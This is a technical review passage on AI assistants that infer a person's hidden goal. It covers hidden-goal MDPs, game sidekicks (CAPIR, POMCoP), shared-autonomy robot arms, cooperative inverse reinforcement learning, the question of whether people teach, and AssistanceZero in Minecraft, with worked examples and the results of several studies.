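A hierarchy does not help if the person is searching for something. Fern and colleagues give the example of a cook who does not know which cupboard holds which ingredient, while the helper does. Suppose the flour is on the left and the sugar on the right, and the cook opens the left door. A helper that assumes the cook knows where everything is might raise the probability of a dish with flour from 0.5 to 0.88. But a cook who doesn't know where things are is equally likely to open either door whatever the dish, so the probability should stay at 0.5.

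Fern and colleagues propose adding the person's beliefs to the hidden part of the state. The helper could then recognise that the person is searching and open the right door, or point to it. The person in their model takes no account of the helper, so the helper need not represent the person's beliefs about the helper. This keeps the extension simpler than models in which each party reasons about the other, but it would still enlarge a problem that was already too big to solve exactly. An early version of their kitchen game had about 140,000 states, and they had to approximate even the cook's own MDP.

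### A dog that helps to catch ghosts

Computer games make the problem of size worse, because every character adds its position to the state. In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) built a helper for a game in which a human shepherd and a computer-controlled dog hunt three ghosts in a maze. The ghosts usually run away when either hunter comes within four steps. Only the shepherd can shoot them, from within three steps, so the dog's job is to cut off their escape. The game breaks the assumption in Fern and Tadepalli's model that the person could finish the task alone.

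In a maze with 100 positions, a shepherd, a dog and three ghosts can be arranged in 100⁵ ways, or 10 billion. CAPIR divides the game into subtasks, one for catching each ghost. A subtask involves only the shepherd, the dog and one ghost, so it has 100³ arrangements, or one million. The program solves the MDP for each subtask before play begins, choosing moves for the shepherd and the dog together. During the game it only has to infer which ghost the player is after.

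The model of the player is a Boltzmann model with one change. The probability that the player makes move u while pursuing ghost i is

P(u | s, i) ∝ exp(max_v Q_i(s, u, v))

where v is the dog's move. The player therefore chooses as if the dog will respond in the best way for the same ghost. Fern and colleagues had computed the person's values as though there were no helper. That would reveal little here, because a lone shepherd often has no good way to catch a ghost.

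Players also change targets. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues give, the player stays with the same ghost with probability 0.8 at each step and switches with probability 0.2. The dog first adjusts its belief for a possible switch, and then applies Bayes' rule to the player's move:

b̄(i) = Σ_j T(j → i) b(j)

b′(i) ∝ b̄(i) P(u | s, i)

Here T(j → i) is the probability of switching from ghost j to ghost i. Suppose the dog assigns a probability of 0.99 to the player wanting ghost A, and 0.005 each to B and C. The player makes two moves, each three times as likely for someone chasing B as for someone chasing A or C. If the dog assumed that the target could not change, it would still give A a probability of 0.95 after both moves. If it allows for switches, which are equally likely to go to either of the other ghosts, the probability of B rises to 0.26 after the first move and 0.54 after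 the second.

Lumière had dealt with changing goals by giving evidence less weight as it aged. CAPIR gets a similar effect from the switching probabilities, which can also represent a preferred order of targets. However, these probabilities also prevent the dog from ever being very sure what the player will do next. With these numbers, the first step of the update limits each ghost's probability to at most 0.8.

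The dog then applies the QMDP rule to the three subtasks, choosing the action with the highest average Q-value across them. It plans as if the current target were the only one, so it ignores whether catching one ghost would make the next easier to catch.

Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with the CAPIR dog and once with a dog controlled by an expert from the research team. They compared the two dogs after each level without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, players judged the CAPIR dog better than the expert's or indistinguishable from it in more than half of the ratings, and they took about as long with either dog. On the fifth level, they judged it better in fewer than a third of the ratings, and better or indistinguishable in more than half. Players took 4.3% longer with the CAPIR dog on average.

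Nguyen and colleagues describe this as near-human performance. The times support that description better than the ratings do. Two equally good dogs should win about equally often, so either dog's wins and ties together should make up at least half of the comparisons. On the fifth level, the players could have preferred the expert in almost half of the comparisons.

In the fourth level, one path through the maze could lead to any of the three ghosts, so a player who took it revealed nothing about the target. The CAPIR dog then needed several turns to identify the target, and the expert guessed it sooner. When players took a different path, the CAPIR dog helped efficiently and got good ratings.

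### Acting to find out

A dog in that position might do better to ask, or to stand where it could help with more than one ghost. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) describes a planner for game sidekicks that accounts for how a sidekick's actions will affect what it knows about the player's intentions. The planner can choose actions that reveal those intentions or hedge against uncertainty about them.

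Suppose a dog must guard one of two exits. The correct exit is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, while a junction between them is worth 6 whichever ghost the player wants. The dog can also watch the player for a turn, which loses one point, or ask, which loses two. At even odds, the QMDP rule gives these scores:

| Action | QMDP score | Value if the player's next move reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
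| Guard either exit | 5 | 5 |
| Guard the junction | 6 | 6 |
| Watch for a turn | **9** | 7 |
| Ask | 8 | **8** |

The QMDP rule can hedge, since it scores the junction higher than either exit. But it overrates waiting. In the corridor between the two rooms, for example, it has the dog watch. If the next move reveals nothing, the dog's best option is then to ask anyway, for a total of 7 points.

A planner that works in belief space avoids this error by simulating what the dog will know later. POMCoP does so with the version of Monte Carlo tree search that David Silver and Joel Veness developed for POMDPs in 2010. For each simulated game, it draws a target for the player from the current belief. It then simulates the dog's actions and the player's replies, and stores the results in a tree that branches on the dog's possible actions and observations. It tries promising actions more often than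 poor ones, and after many simulations it takes the action with the highest average result.

If the player walks down the same corridor for either ghost, simulations with both targets reach the same point in the tree, because the tree does not branch on the hidden target. The dog must then make one choice for both. Asking leads to a separate branch for each answer, so the dog can choose the correct exit in each. In the search, asking is therefore worth 8 and watching 7. If the player's next move would instead identify the target with 88% accuracy, watching would be worth 0.88 × 10 − 1 = 7.8, and with 98% accuracy it would be worth 8.8. The planner asks unless the next move is likely enough to reveal the target.

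This kind of search needs many simulations before each move, and a model of both how the player will move and how they will answer. QMDP, by contrast, can compute its values before the game. Macindoe's doctoral thesis (2013) explored other approximate methods to make planning for sidekicks practical.

### Sharing a joystick with a robot

A person steering a robot arm constantly gives the robot new evidence, so asking the person questions is less useful. The interaction also has no natural turns, and the arm's position and speed vary continuously. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) models the problem as a POMDP in which only the object the person wants to grasp is hidden. Hindsight optimization is another name for the QMDP approximation.

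Most earlier systems first predicted a single goal and then helped the person reach it, often by blending the person's command with the robot's own plan. The robot's plan got more weight as confidence in the prediction increased. In a cluttered scene, the prediction may stay uncertain until the hand has almost reached the object, so the person gets little help before then.

Javdani and colleagues start from a cost for being away from a target, which is one particular way to grasp an object. If d is the distance to the target, the cost at each moment is

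C = α if d > δ, and C = αd/δ if d ≤ δ

This represents a person who moves steadily towards an object and slows down near it to line up the hand. The robot adds a penalty for departing from the person's command, (a − D(u))², where a is the robot's action, u is the joystick input and D(u) is the motion the input would produce without help.

To estimate the remaining cost V_g for goal g, the robot assumes that the person lets go of the joystick and that it finishes the movement alone. (The rollouts of Fern and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that the person finishes alone.) If the arm moves at speed v, adding up the cost along the way gives

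V_g = (α/v)(d − δ/2) for d > δ, and V_g = αd²/(2δv) for d ≤ δ

Far from the target, each centimetre of progress reduces the remaining cost by the same amount. Within δ of the target, each centimetre reduces it by less than the one before, so the robot gradually helps less and leaves the final adjustment to the person. An object usually has several possible grasps, and the robot uses the one with the lowest remaining cost.

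### Reading the joystick

The probability of a joystick input, given the goal, is

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

where x is the position of the arm and Q_g is the remaining cost after input u. The difference between Q_g and V_g measures how wasteful the input would be for someone with that goal. (The exact model uses a smoothed version of the minimum cost, for which Javdani and colleagues substitute the ordinary minimum to save time.) If an input is ideal for reaching the cup but wastes two units of cost for the canteen, it is e², or 7.4, times as likely from someone who wants the cup. Starting from even odds, the probability of the cup rises to 0.88.

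The robot infers the person's goal only from the joystick inputs, not from the arm's path. If it moved towards the cup and then treated that movement as the person's choice, its own action would make it more confident that the person wanted the cup. The experts in the Lumière study had made the same mistake with their own advice.

### Why the robot helps before it is sure

The robot averages the remaining costs over its belief and moves in the direction that reduces the average fastest. Far from the objects, this direction is a weighted sum of the directions to all of them. Suppose that the cup is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left of the hand, and the canteen is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. With a maximum strength of 1 for help towards a single known goal, the robot's help is

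p × (0.8 forward, 0.6 left) + (1 − p) × (0.8 forward, 0.6 right)

where p is the probability of the cup. At even odds the sideways parts cancel, and the robot moves straight ahead with a strength of 0.8. If the person pushes left and p rises to 0.88, the forward part stays at 0.8 and a leftward part of 0.46 appears.

After 40 cm, the hand is directly between the objects and no movement helps with both. The strength of the help is now 2p − 1, which is zero at even odds and 0.76 when p is 0.88. The robot needs the person to choose, but it doesn't have to ask, because the person must push left or right anyway to reach the object, and that input resolves the uncertainty. The doors to the kitchen and the office allowed no shared progress like that of the first 40 cm, because each door was useful for only one destination.

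### Ten people and three objects

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a blending system by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa. Both methods inferred the person's goal in the same way, so they differed only in how they used the resulting belief to help. The blending system gave no help until the hand came within a set distance of a possible target.

Ten people with experience in robotics steered a robot arm with two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. None had used either system before. Each person grasped each object once with each system, and half of them began with blending. They finished faster with the hindsight method than with blending (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021).

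The ten participants did not like the hindsight method better than blending. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system at 4.1 for the hindsight method and 4.9 for blending. Asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight), they averaged 2.9, where 4 would be neutral. Neither result was statistically significant. But the average preference is about two standard errors below neutral, given a standard deviation of 1.76, so ten people may have been too few to confirm a real preference for blending.

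The participants knew that the hindsight method was quicker but felt more in control with blending. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. The cost function penalised the robot for departing from the joystick command, but it had no term for how surprising or unwelcome a movement felt.

### Three bites of food

The result changed when the task became harder. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues asked people to position a fork held by a robot arm above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so people had to switch between three modes to move and turn the fork. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person tried direct control, blending, the hindsight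 method and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

With the hindsight method, people were faster, switched modes less often and speared the intended bite more often than with blending or direct control. Eight of the 22 never switched modes with it. This time they also liked it more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control.

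Much of the difference came from the difficult part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, which people had to do near the start and for every bite. The hindsight method could help with this immediately. For 69% of the time, the blending system's confidence in the goal was too low for it to help. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, and by then people had done most of the difficult part themselves.

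Full autonomy was fastest, but some people disliked it because it ignored which bite they wanted. With the hindsight method, if the camera gave the wrong position for a bite, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. The person's true target was not on the robot's list of goals, so the robot could not infer it from any joystick input.

The same approach can help a robot stay out of someone's way. In a second experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes, and a person and the robot could not easily work on the same box at once. With the hindsight method, the robot moved towards boxes that the person was unlikely to be using, and changed course if the person did. People spent less time waiting and less time in collision with the robot than with a system that predicted one box and then stuck to that prediction.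 The effect on total time was mixed, partly because the other system used a better motion planner once it had made its prediction.

### People who adapt to the help

Participants in the grasping study also behaved in ways that its model of the person left out. Some who preferred the hindsight method learned to let the robot do most of the work and added only small corrections. One never pushed the joystick along one axis, because the robot always moved that way unaided. Several who preferred blending fought the robot's movements. The robot treated all these inputs as if the person were steering an arm without help. A push to the right meant to cancel an unwanted drift to the left would therefore count as evidence that the person wanted an object on the right.

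The game planners have a similar limitation. CAPIR models the player as expecting the best possible help with the chosen ghost, even after the dog has run towards a different one. POMCoP can plan around a player's answer to a question, but only with probabilities that the designer has supplied. In all these systems, the modelled person may react to a door, a dog or a moving arm, but the rule for reacting is an input to the planner and does not change when the helper adopts a different strategy. The person never takes a longer path just to make the goal clear. In 2015, Javdani and colleagues proposed replacing this fixed rule by extending their model to a stochastic game, in which the person's inputs could depend on the help the person expected.

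## 2016: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes the person a second player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues described a game of this kind in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They started from inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring rewards from behaviour that the COACH group had considered using with caregivers. They saw two obstacles to building a helpful robot this way. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot little, because they never show it where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

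The coffee problem disappears if the robot's fixed aim is to maximise the person's reward, which it must learn. To allow for teaching, the model must also let the person take the robot into account when choosing actions.

### One reward, two players

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see |
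| A_H, A_R | The person's actions and the robot's actions |
| T(s′ \| s, a_H, a_R) | Probability of reaching s′ after both have acted in s |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players |
| P₀(s, θ) | Joint distribution of the starting state and θ, which both players know |
| γ | Discount factor |

The game begins with a draw from P₀. Only the person sees θ, which never changes. At each step both players look at the state, choose their actions at the same time, and then see what the other did.

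A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximizes expected total reward. Since the players share the reward, the person gains whenever the robot learns something useful about θ. Teaching the robot can therefore be worth some effort for the person, even though the reward function contains no bonus for it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the name to this incentive.

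### One planner for both players

Planning for a team whose members see different things is usually much harder than solving a POMDP. The general problem is complete for NEXP, a class in which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

To show this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule δ, which assigns an action to every possible θ. The person looks up their own θ and acts accordingly. The coordinator then rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed something else:

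b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a_H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Every pair of policies in the game has a matching coordinator policy with the same value, so solving the POMDP solves the game. It also follows that in some optimal pair, the robot's policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, and the person's policy depends only on those and θ. The robot can forget the history once it has updated its belief, but the person has to keep track of what the robot believes.

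A person with |A_H| actions has |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules, so three actions and 101 values of θ give about 10⁴⁸, too many to check one by one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to avoid listing them. Once the planner has fixed the robot's reply to each action, it can calculate the best action for a person with any given θ and discard every other rule. If the robot replies once and also has three actions, there are 3³ = 27 plans for its replies. For each plan, the planner compares three actions for each of 101 values of θ, or about 8,000 cases in all.

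Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking game. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The planner still has to solve a POMDP, but it now chooses only among the robot's actions, as in a hidden-goal MDP.

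### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that a person should not always act as if the robot were absent. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what the person made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

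Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects people to act this way concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot acting alone after the lesson should behave as if θ equals this average. (Boutilier's elicitation model also uses average utilities to make its final decision.) At 0.75, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. They are worth only 46.8 to this person, which brings the total with the first two paperclips to 47.84.

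If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each. The total value is 1 + 50 = 51. This choice lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

Given these replies from the robot, making two paperclips yields a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, so the person should make one of each when 92θ is below 51, the total from doing so. The same reasoning for staples gives a lower bound, so the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's replies are still optimal when the person follows this rule, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

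The loss at 0.52 comes from the person's choice. A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone would also respond to one of each by making 50 of each, because a person acting alone has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The person could therefore get 51 from this robot too by making one of each. But if people do act as if alone, no robot can get close to 51 at 0.52 without doing worse for people with other values of θ. Someone who makes two paperclips could just as well have θ at 0.95, and responding with 50 of each would lower the average value of the robot's output from 67.5 to 50.

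Averages over all values of θ show how much each part of the interaction contributes:

| Person | Robot | Total at θ = 0.52 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | Ignores the person's action | 51.04 | 51.50 |
| Acts as if alone | Infers θ from solo behaviour | 47.84 | 69.00 |
| Teaches | Infers θ from teaching | 51.00 | 69.27 |
| Acts as if alone | Knows θ from the start | 51.04 | 69.28 |

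Watching a person who acts as if alone raises the average by 17.5, and teaching adds only another 0.27. The example proves that acting as if alone can be a mistake, but here the mistake affects few people. Teaching helps more when the efficient actions for different goals look alike.

In one version of the cooking game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot prepares meat first. A solo person who wants soup might start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich might start with meat or bread. If the choice is random and both dishes are equally likely, seeing the person prepare bread raises the probability of a sandwich only to 0.6. In the CIRL solution, someone who wants soup always prepares tomatoes, and someone who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing serves only as a signal,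 and the pair can still finish in two rounds because the sandwich needs three portions and two players can prepare four. Malik and colleagues found that the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the pair with the solo person failed up to half the time as the number of recipes grew.

### A simulated teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation task on a grid. During the first half of each game, the person steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random position and had to collect reward on its own. The reward at each point depended on the point's distance from several known centres and on weights θ, random numbers between −1 and 1 that the robot had to learn.

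The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act as if alone but with some noise. A solo demonstrator simply maximised reward during the demonstration. The teaching demonstrator chose a path τ by the rule

maximise φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up the features of the places on the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The constant η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match that expectation. In one example with two good areas, the teacher visited both, while the solo demonstrator went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

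The experiment compared the two demonstrators on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 or 10 features. Teaching led to lower regret and, by two other measures, more accurate reward estimates (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three measures). These figures show that the advantage was consistent, but not how large it was.

Regret also depended on how consistently the robot expected people to act, and was lowest at an intermediate setting. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected almost perfect behaviour, many different weights predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which weights were right.

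No human took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned. The robot modeled the person as acting alone throughout. The experiment therefore measured how much a person can gain by adapting to such a robot, and did not test a robot that interprets the person's actions as teaching.

### Fixing the person's policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ stands for a particular goal state. They see the main difference as Fern and colleagues' treatment of the person as part of the environment. CIRL makes the person a decision-maker, which is necessary to represent the person's incentive to teach.

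"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is right about the person but describes the goal too narrowly. In a hidden-goal MDP the reward is R(s, g, a), and Fern and colleagues allow goals to have "arbitrary impact on the reward function", so a goal can be a set of weights on paperclips and staples as well as a place to reach. If θ has finitely many possible values, each value can be a goal with its own reward function, so the helper is uncertain about the same thing in both models.

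If the person's policy in a CIRL game is also fixed, so that it gives the probability of each action for every state and θ, it can serve as π in a hidden-goal MDP. The difference in timing disappears if the helper moves first, the state stores its choice, and π ignores that choice. The helper action MDP already stores the helper's last offer in the state. Apart from details such as discounting, the robot's side of the game is then a hidden-goal MDP. Malik and colleagues likewise introduce their cooking task first as a POMDP in which the person follows a fixed policy, and then as a CIRL game.

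A hidden-goal helper can therefore benefit from teaching if its designer includes teaching in the person's policy, π. With θ in steps of 0.01, the office-supplies game has 101 goals. If π describes a person acting alone, the best helper responds to two paperclips by making 90 more, and the total at θ = 0.52 is 47.84. If π instead has people with θ between 0.446 and 0.554 make one of each item, the total with the best helper rises to 51. The hidden-goal model accepts either policy as an input, but it cannot be used to determine which one the person should follow.

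Solving CIRL requires finding the person's and the robot's policies together because each depends on the other. Making one of each signals near-indifference only if nearly indifferent people tend to do it, and they have a reason to do it only if the robot understands the signal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) treats hidden-goal MDPs and CIRL as earlier names for one model, the assistance game, and calls the best helper for a fixed person a "best response". On this view, Fern and colleagues had worked out how to approximate the helper's best response before anyone had described the whole game.

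A hidden-goal MDP represents communication through transitions that depend on the goal. In CIRL, saying something is one of the person's actions, and they choose what to say based on how the robot will respond.

### COACH is further away

The table compares both models with the 2005 version of COACH:

| | COACH | Hidden-goal MDP | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the helper | The person's responsiveness; the exact state of the hands and water | The goal, from a finite list | The reward parameter θ, which can be continuous |
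| Who wrote the reward | The designers, who adjusted one reward function for all patients | The designer, with a separate reward function for each goal | The designer sets its form; the person's θ completes it |
| Does the person plan around the helper? | No, they react with fixed probabilities | No, they follow a fixed policy | Yes |
| Turn order | The aid acts and the person reacts | The two alternate | Both act at once, though a game can also use turns |
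| Aim | Clean hands with few prompts | The highest reward for the person's goal | The highest reward for the person's θ, with both players contributing |

COACH differs from CIRL in a more basic way than the hidden-goal model does. The designers gave the program its whole reward function, so nothing the patient did could change how much clean hands mattered compared with being left alone. Boutilier's preference elicitation is closer to CIRL in this respect because it treats the utility function as hidden.

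Turning COACH into a CIRL game would require adding a hidden weight for the patient's dislike of prompts and treating the patient as a player who knows their own reward function, tracks what the aid believes and chooses informative actions. Someone who has forgotten whether they have used the soap is unlikely to do this. A fixed model of the patient's behaviour, combined with uncertainty about what they want, would suit this patient better than either the 2005 model or the full game.

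### What if people don't teach?

People without dementia may not follow the optimal policy either. The coordinator's solution assumes that someone can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave open how two independent players would settle on matching policies, especially when several pairs are equally good. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* adds that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it well, since a teacher must consider both the task and how the robot learns.

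A robot that assumes a person is teaching it can draw the wrong conclusion when the person is not. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is not teaching is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show this. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and nobody walks on forbidden grass. If someone then uses the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is not teaching lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A robot that assumes the person is teaching lowers it to zero, which is unjustified if the person was not.

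Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games with a shared reward. Write V(person, robot) for the expected reward of each pair. Then

V(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ V(teaches, expects solo) ≥ V(solo, expects solo) ≥ V(solo, expects teaching)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot gives the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because the teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a solo-model robot as the solo person does. So if the robot must be wrong about the person, it is better to mistake a teacher for a solo person than the reverse.

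They also used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and that the learner's later points would count towards their bonus. A program then had to identify the reward function from the moves.

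The program built on the teaching model did worst with people who were not trying to teach, as the ranking predicts. Even with people who were trying, it did slightly worse than the program built on the solo model, though this difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the teaching-model program's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the solo-model program's accuracy hardly changed. But 90% was still higher than the solo-model program's accuracy in the simulation, so the mix explains only part of the result, and real teachers must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

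A more accurate model of people's behaviour might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that better predicts people's actions is worse at inferring their goals. Its likelihood for the true goals is 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. (They print an exponent of 3, which would reverse the comparison, but their numbers require 2.) The result depends on both models giving the two goals equal starting probabilities, although two thirds of the observations come from one goal. With the correct starting probabilities, the more predictive model would also be better at inferring the goals.

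Malik and colleagues found less reason to worry about the robot's expectations. They extended CIRL to people who make mistakes by replacing the person's best action with a Boltzmann choice, based on values that take account of the robot's future replies. They then simulated every combination of person and robot in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of games that ended with the right dish:

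| Person | Robot expects teaching | Expects noisy teaching | Expects solo | Expects noisy solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, with noise | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Solo | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Solo, with noise | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's expectations. A robot that expected a perfectly rational solo person did as well with a teacher as the CIRL robots did. With a solo person, the robot that expected teaching scored slightly higher than the robot with the correct model. A correct best response should not lose this comparison on average, so the gap is probably due to chance or approximation. With a noisy solo person, the robot with the correct model did clearly better.

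They also ran a small pilot study, in which 12 people cooked with a CIRL robot and a solo-model robot on a screen. The participants knew which robot was designed to expect teaching. The CIRL robot's advantage was not quite statistically significant over all tasks (p = 0.08), and it was significant only on tasks with five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. This suggests that some people teach without special instruction, but ten of the participants had a technical background, and the instructions had told participants that one robot was a "student".

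### A robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer the objection differently. They argue that a robot should expect the person to teach it because this expectation gives the person more control over the result, even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the next block, and then the robot places the last one.

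A solo person who wants A always places a block at the side, while one who wants L does so half the time. If the robot gave A a probability of b beforehand, a block at the side raises this to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new probability is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes L. Placing a block on top would not help someone who wants A, because that block is wrong for A and the robot would then complete L at the side. The person therefore cannot get A whenever b is below one third. Making the robot more confident that people act rationally does not help, because placing a block at the side is perfectly rational for both shapes.

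Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ambiguity with one more round of reasoning. They imagine a person working with a solo-model robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If the person wants L, a block on top is slightly better than one at the side, because it rules out A and makes the robot's response more reliable. A rational person who wants L therefore starts on top, so a block at the side means the person wants A. A robot that follows this reasoning completes either shape correctly, whatever it believed beforehand.

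They prove that one such round gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal ends up with its own signals and sending them loses no reward. The office-supplies game does not meet this condition, because three actions cannot identify every value of θ and making one of each item reduces the person's own output.

The block game also shows when Milli and Dragan's warning applies. These are the chances of building the right shape if the robot's initial belief is correct:

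| Person | Robot | A has probability 0.2 | A has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Expects solo | 80% | 75% |
| Teaches | Expects solo | 80% | 100% |
| Solo | Expects teaching | 60% | 75% |
| Teaches | Expects teaching | 100% | 100% |

When both shapes are equally likely, the two robots do the same thing. When A is unlikely, the robot that expects teaching is better only if more than half of people teach. In Milli and Dragan's data, 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model. At that rate, the robot that expects teaching would succeed 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the other robot. But the 70% figure comes from a different task, and people in that experiment departed from the model in ways that no simple mixture captured.

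The solo-model robot reaches 80% by always building L, so everyone who wants A fails, however experienced they are. With the other robot, people who want L fail only if they start at the side, and they can learn to start on top. The case for a robot that expects teaching is therefore stronger if someone uses it every day than if they meet it once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so their results don't show how quickly people would learn.

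*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a person and an assistant could learn to coordinate by playing the same game repeatedly. It measures their joint regret and allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, as long as the sequence is fixed in advance. If the preferences can adapt during play, there are provable limits on how well the pair can learn.

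In all these games, the person knows what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) instead simulates people who are still learning which options are good for them. A robot with the correct model of their learning usually improved their results, but one that treated them as nearly optimal could leave them worse off than no robot at all, because it mistook their early experiments for settled preferences.

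## 2018 to today: helpers that again plan against a model of the person

Malik and colleagues had made CIRL fast enough for a game with six recipes. Everyday tasks have far more possible goals, and designers can program only the robot's half of an optimal pair of policies. Much of the later work therefore fixes a model of the person in advance and computes only the helper's best response to it. According to *AssistanceZero*, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding the best response to a fixed policy for the person is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

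As the comparison with CIRL showed, that POMDP is nearly a hidden-goal MDP. Shah and colleagues' definition also allows parts of the world to be hidden, but according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), they did not study the consequences, and earlier analyses of assistance games assumed that both parties see everything.

With an exact solution of the POMDP, the helper acts while still unsure and asks only when the answer matters. Suppose someone is making one of two soups. Both start with onions, then one needs tomatoes and the other cream. As in the example with two rooms, preparing the right thing saves one unit of effort, preparing the wrong thing wastes three, and asking a question has a penalty of 0.2. The helper should chop the onions straight away, because it would do so whatever the answer. Once the onions are ready, guessing the next ingredient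 at even odds is worth −1 and asking is worth 0.8. But if the person has meanwhile taken the cream out of the fridge, the helper can save a full unit without asking. The QMDP rule would also begin with the onions, but would then wait rather than ask.

### A house that only one builder can see

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, tested this approach in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with cubic blocks. The person sees a transparent plan of a house laid over the building site. The helper sees the site and what the person does, but not the plan. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and the helper cannot ask questions.

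Each correct placement or removal earns one point and each incorrect one loses a point, whoever makes it. If the helper thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If we ignore what the helper might learn by waiting, it should place the block when p is above one half. The helper can dig out the foundation with little knowledge of the plan, but it must know a lot more to add the final decorations.

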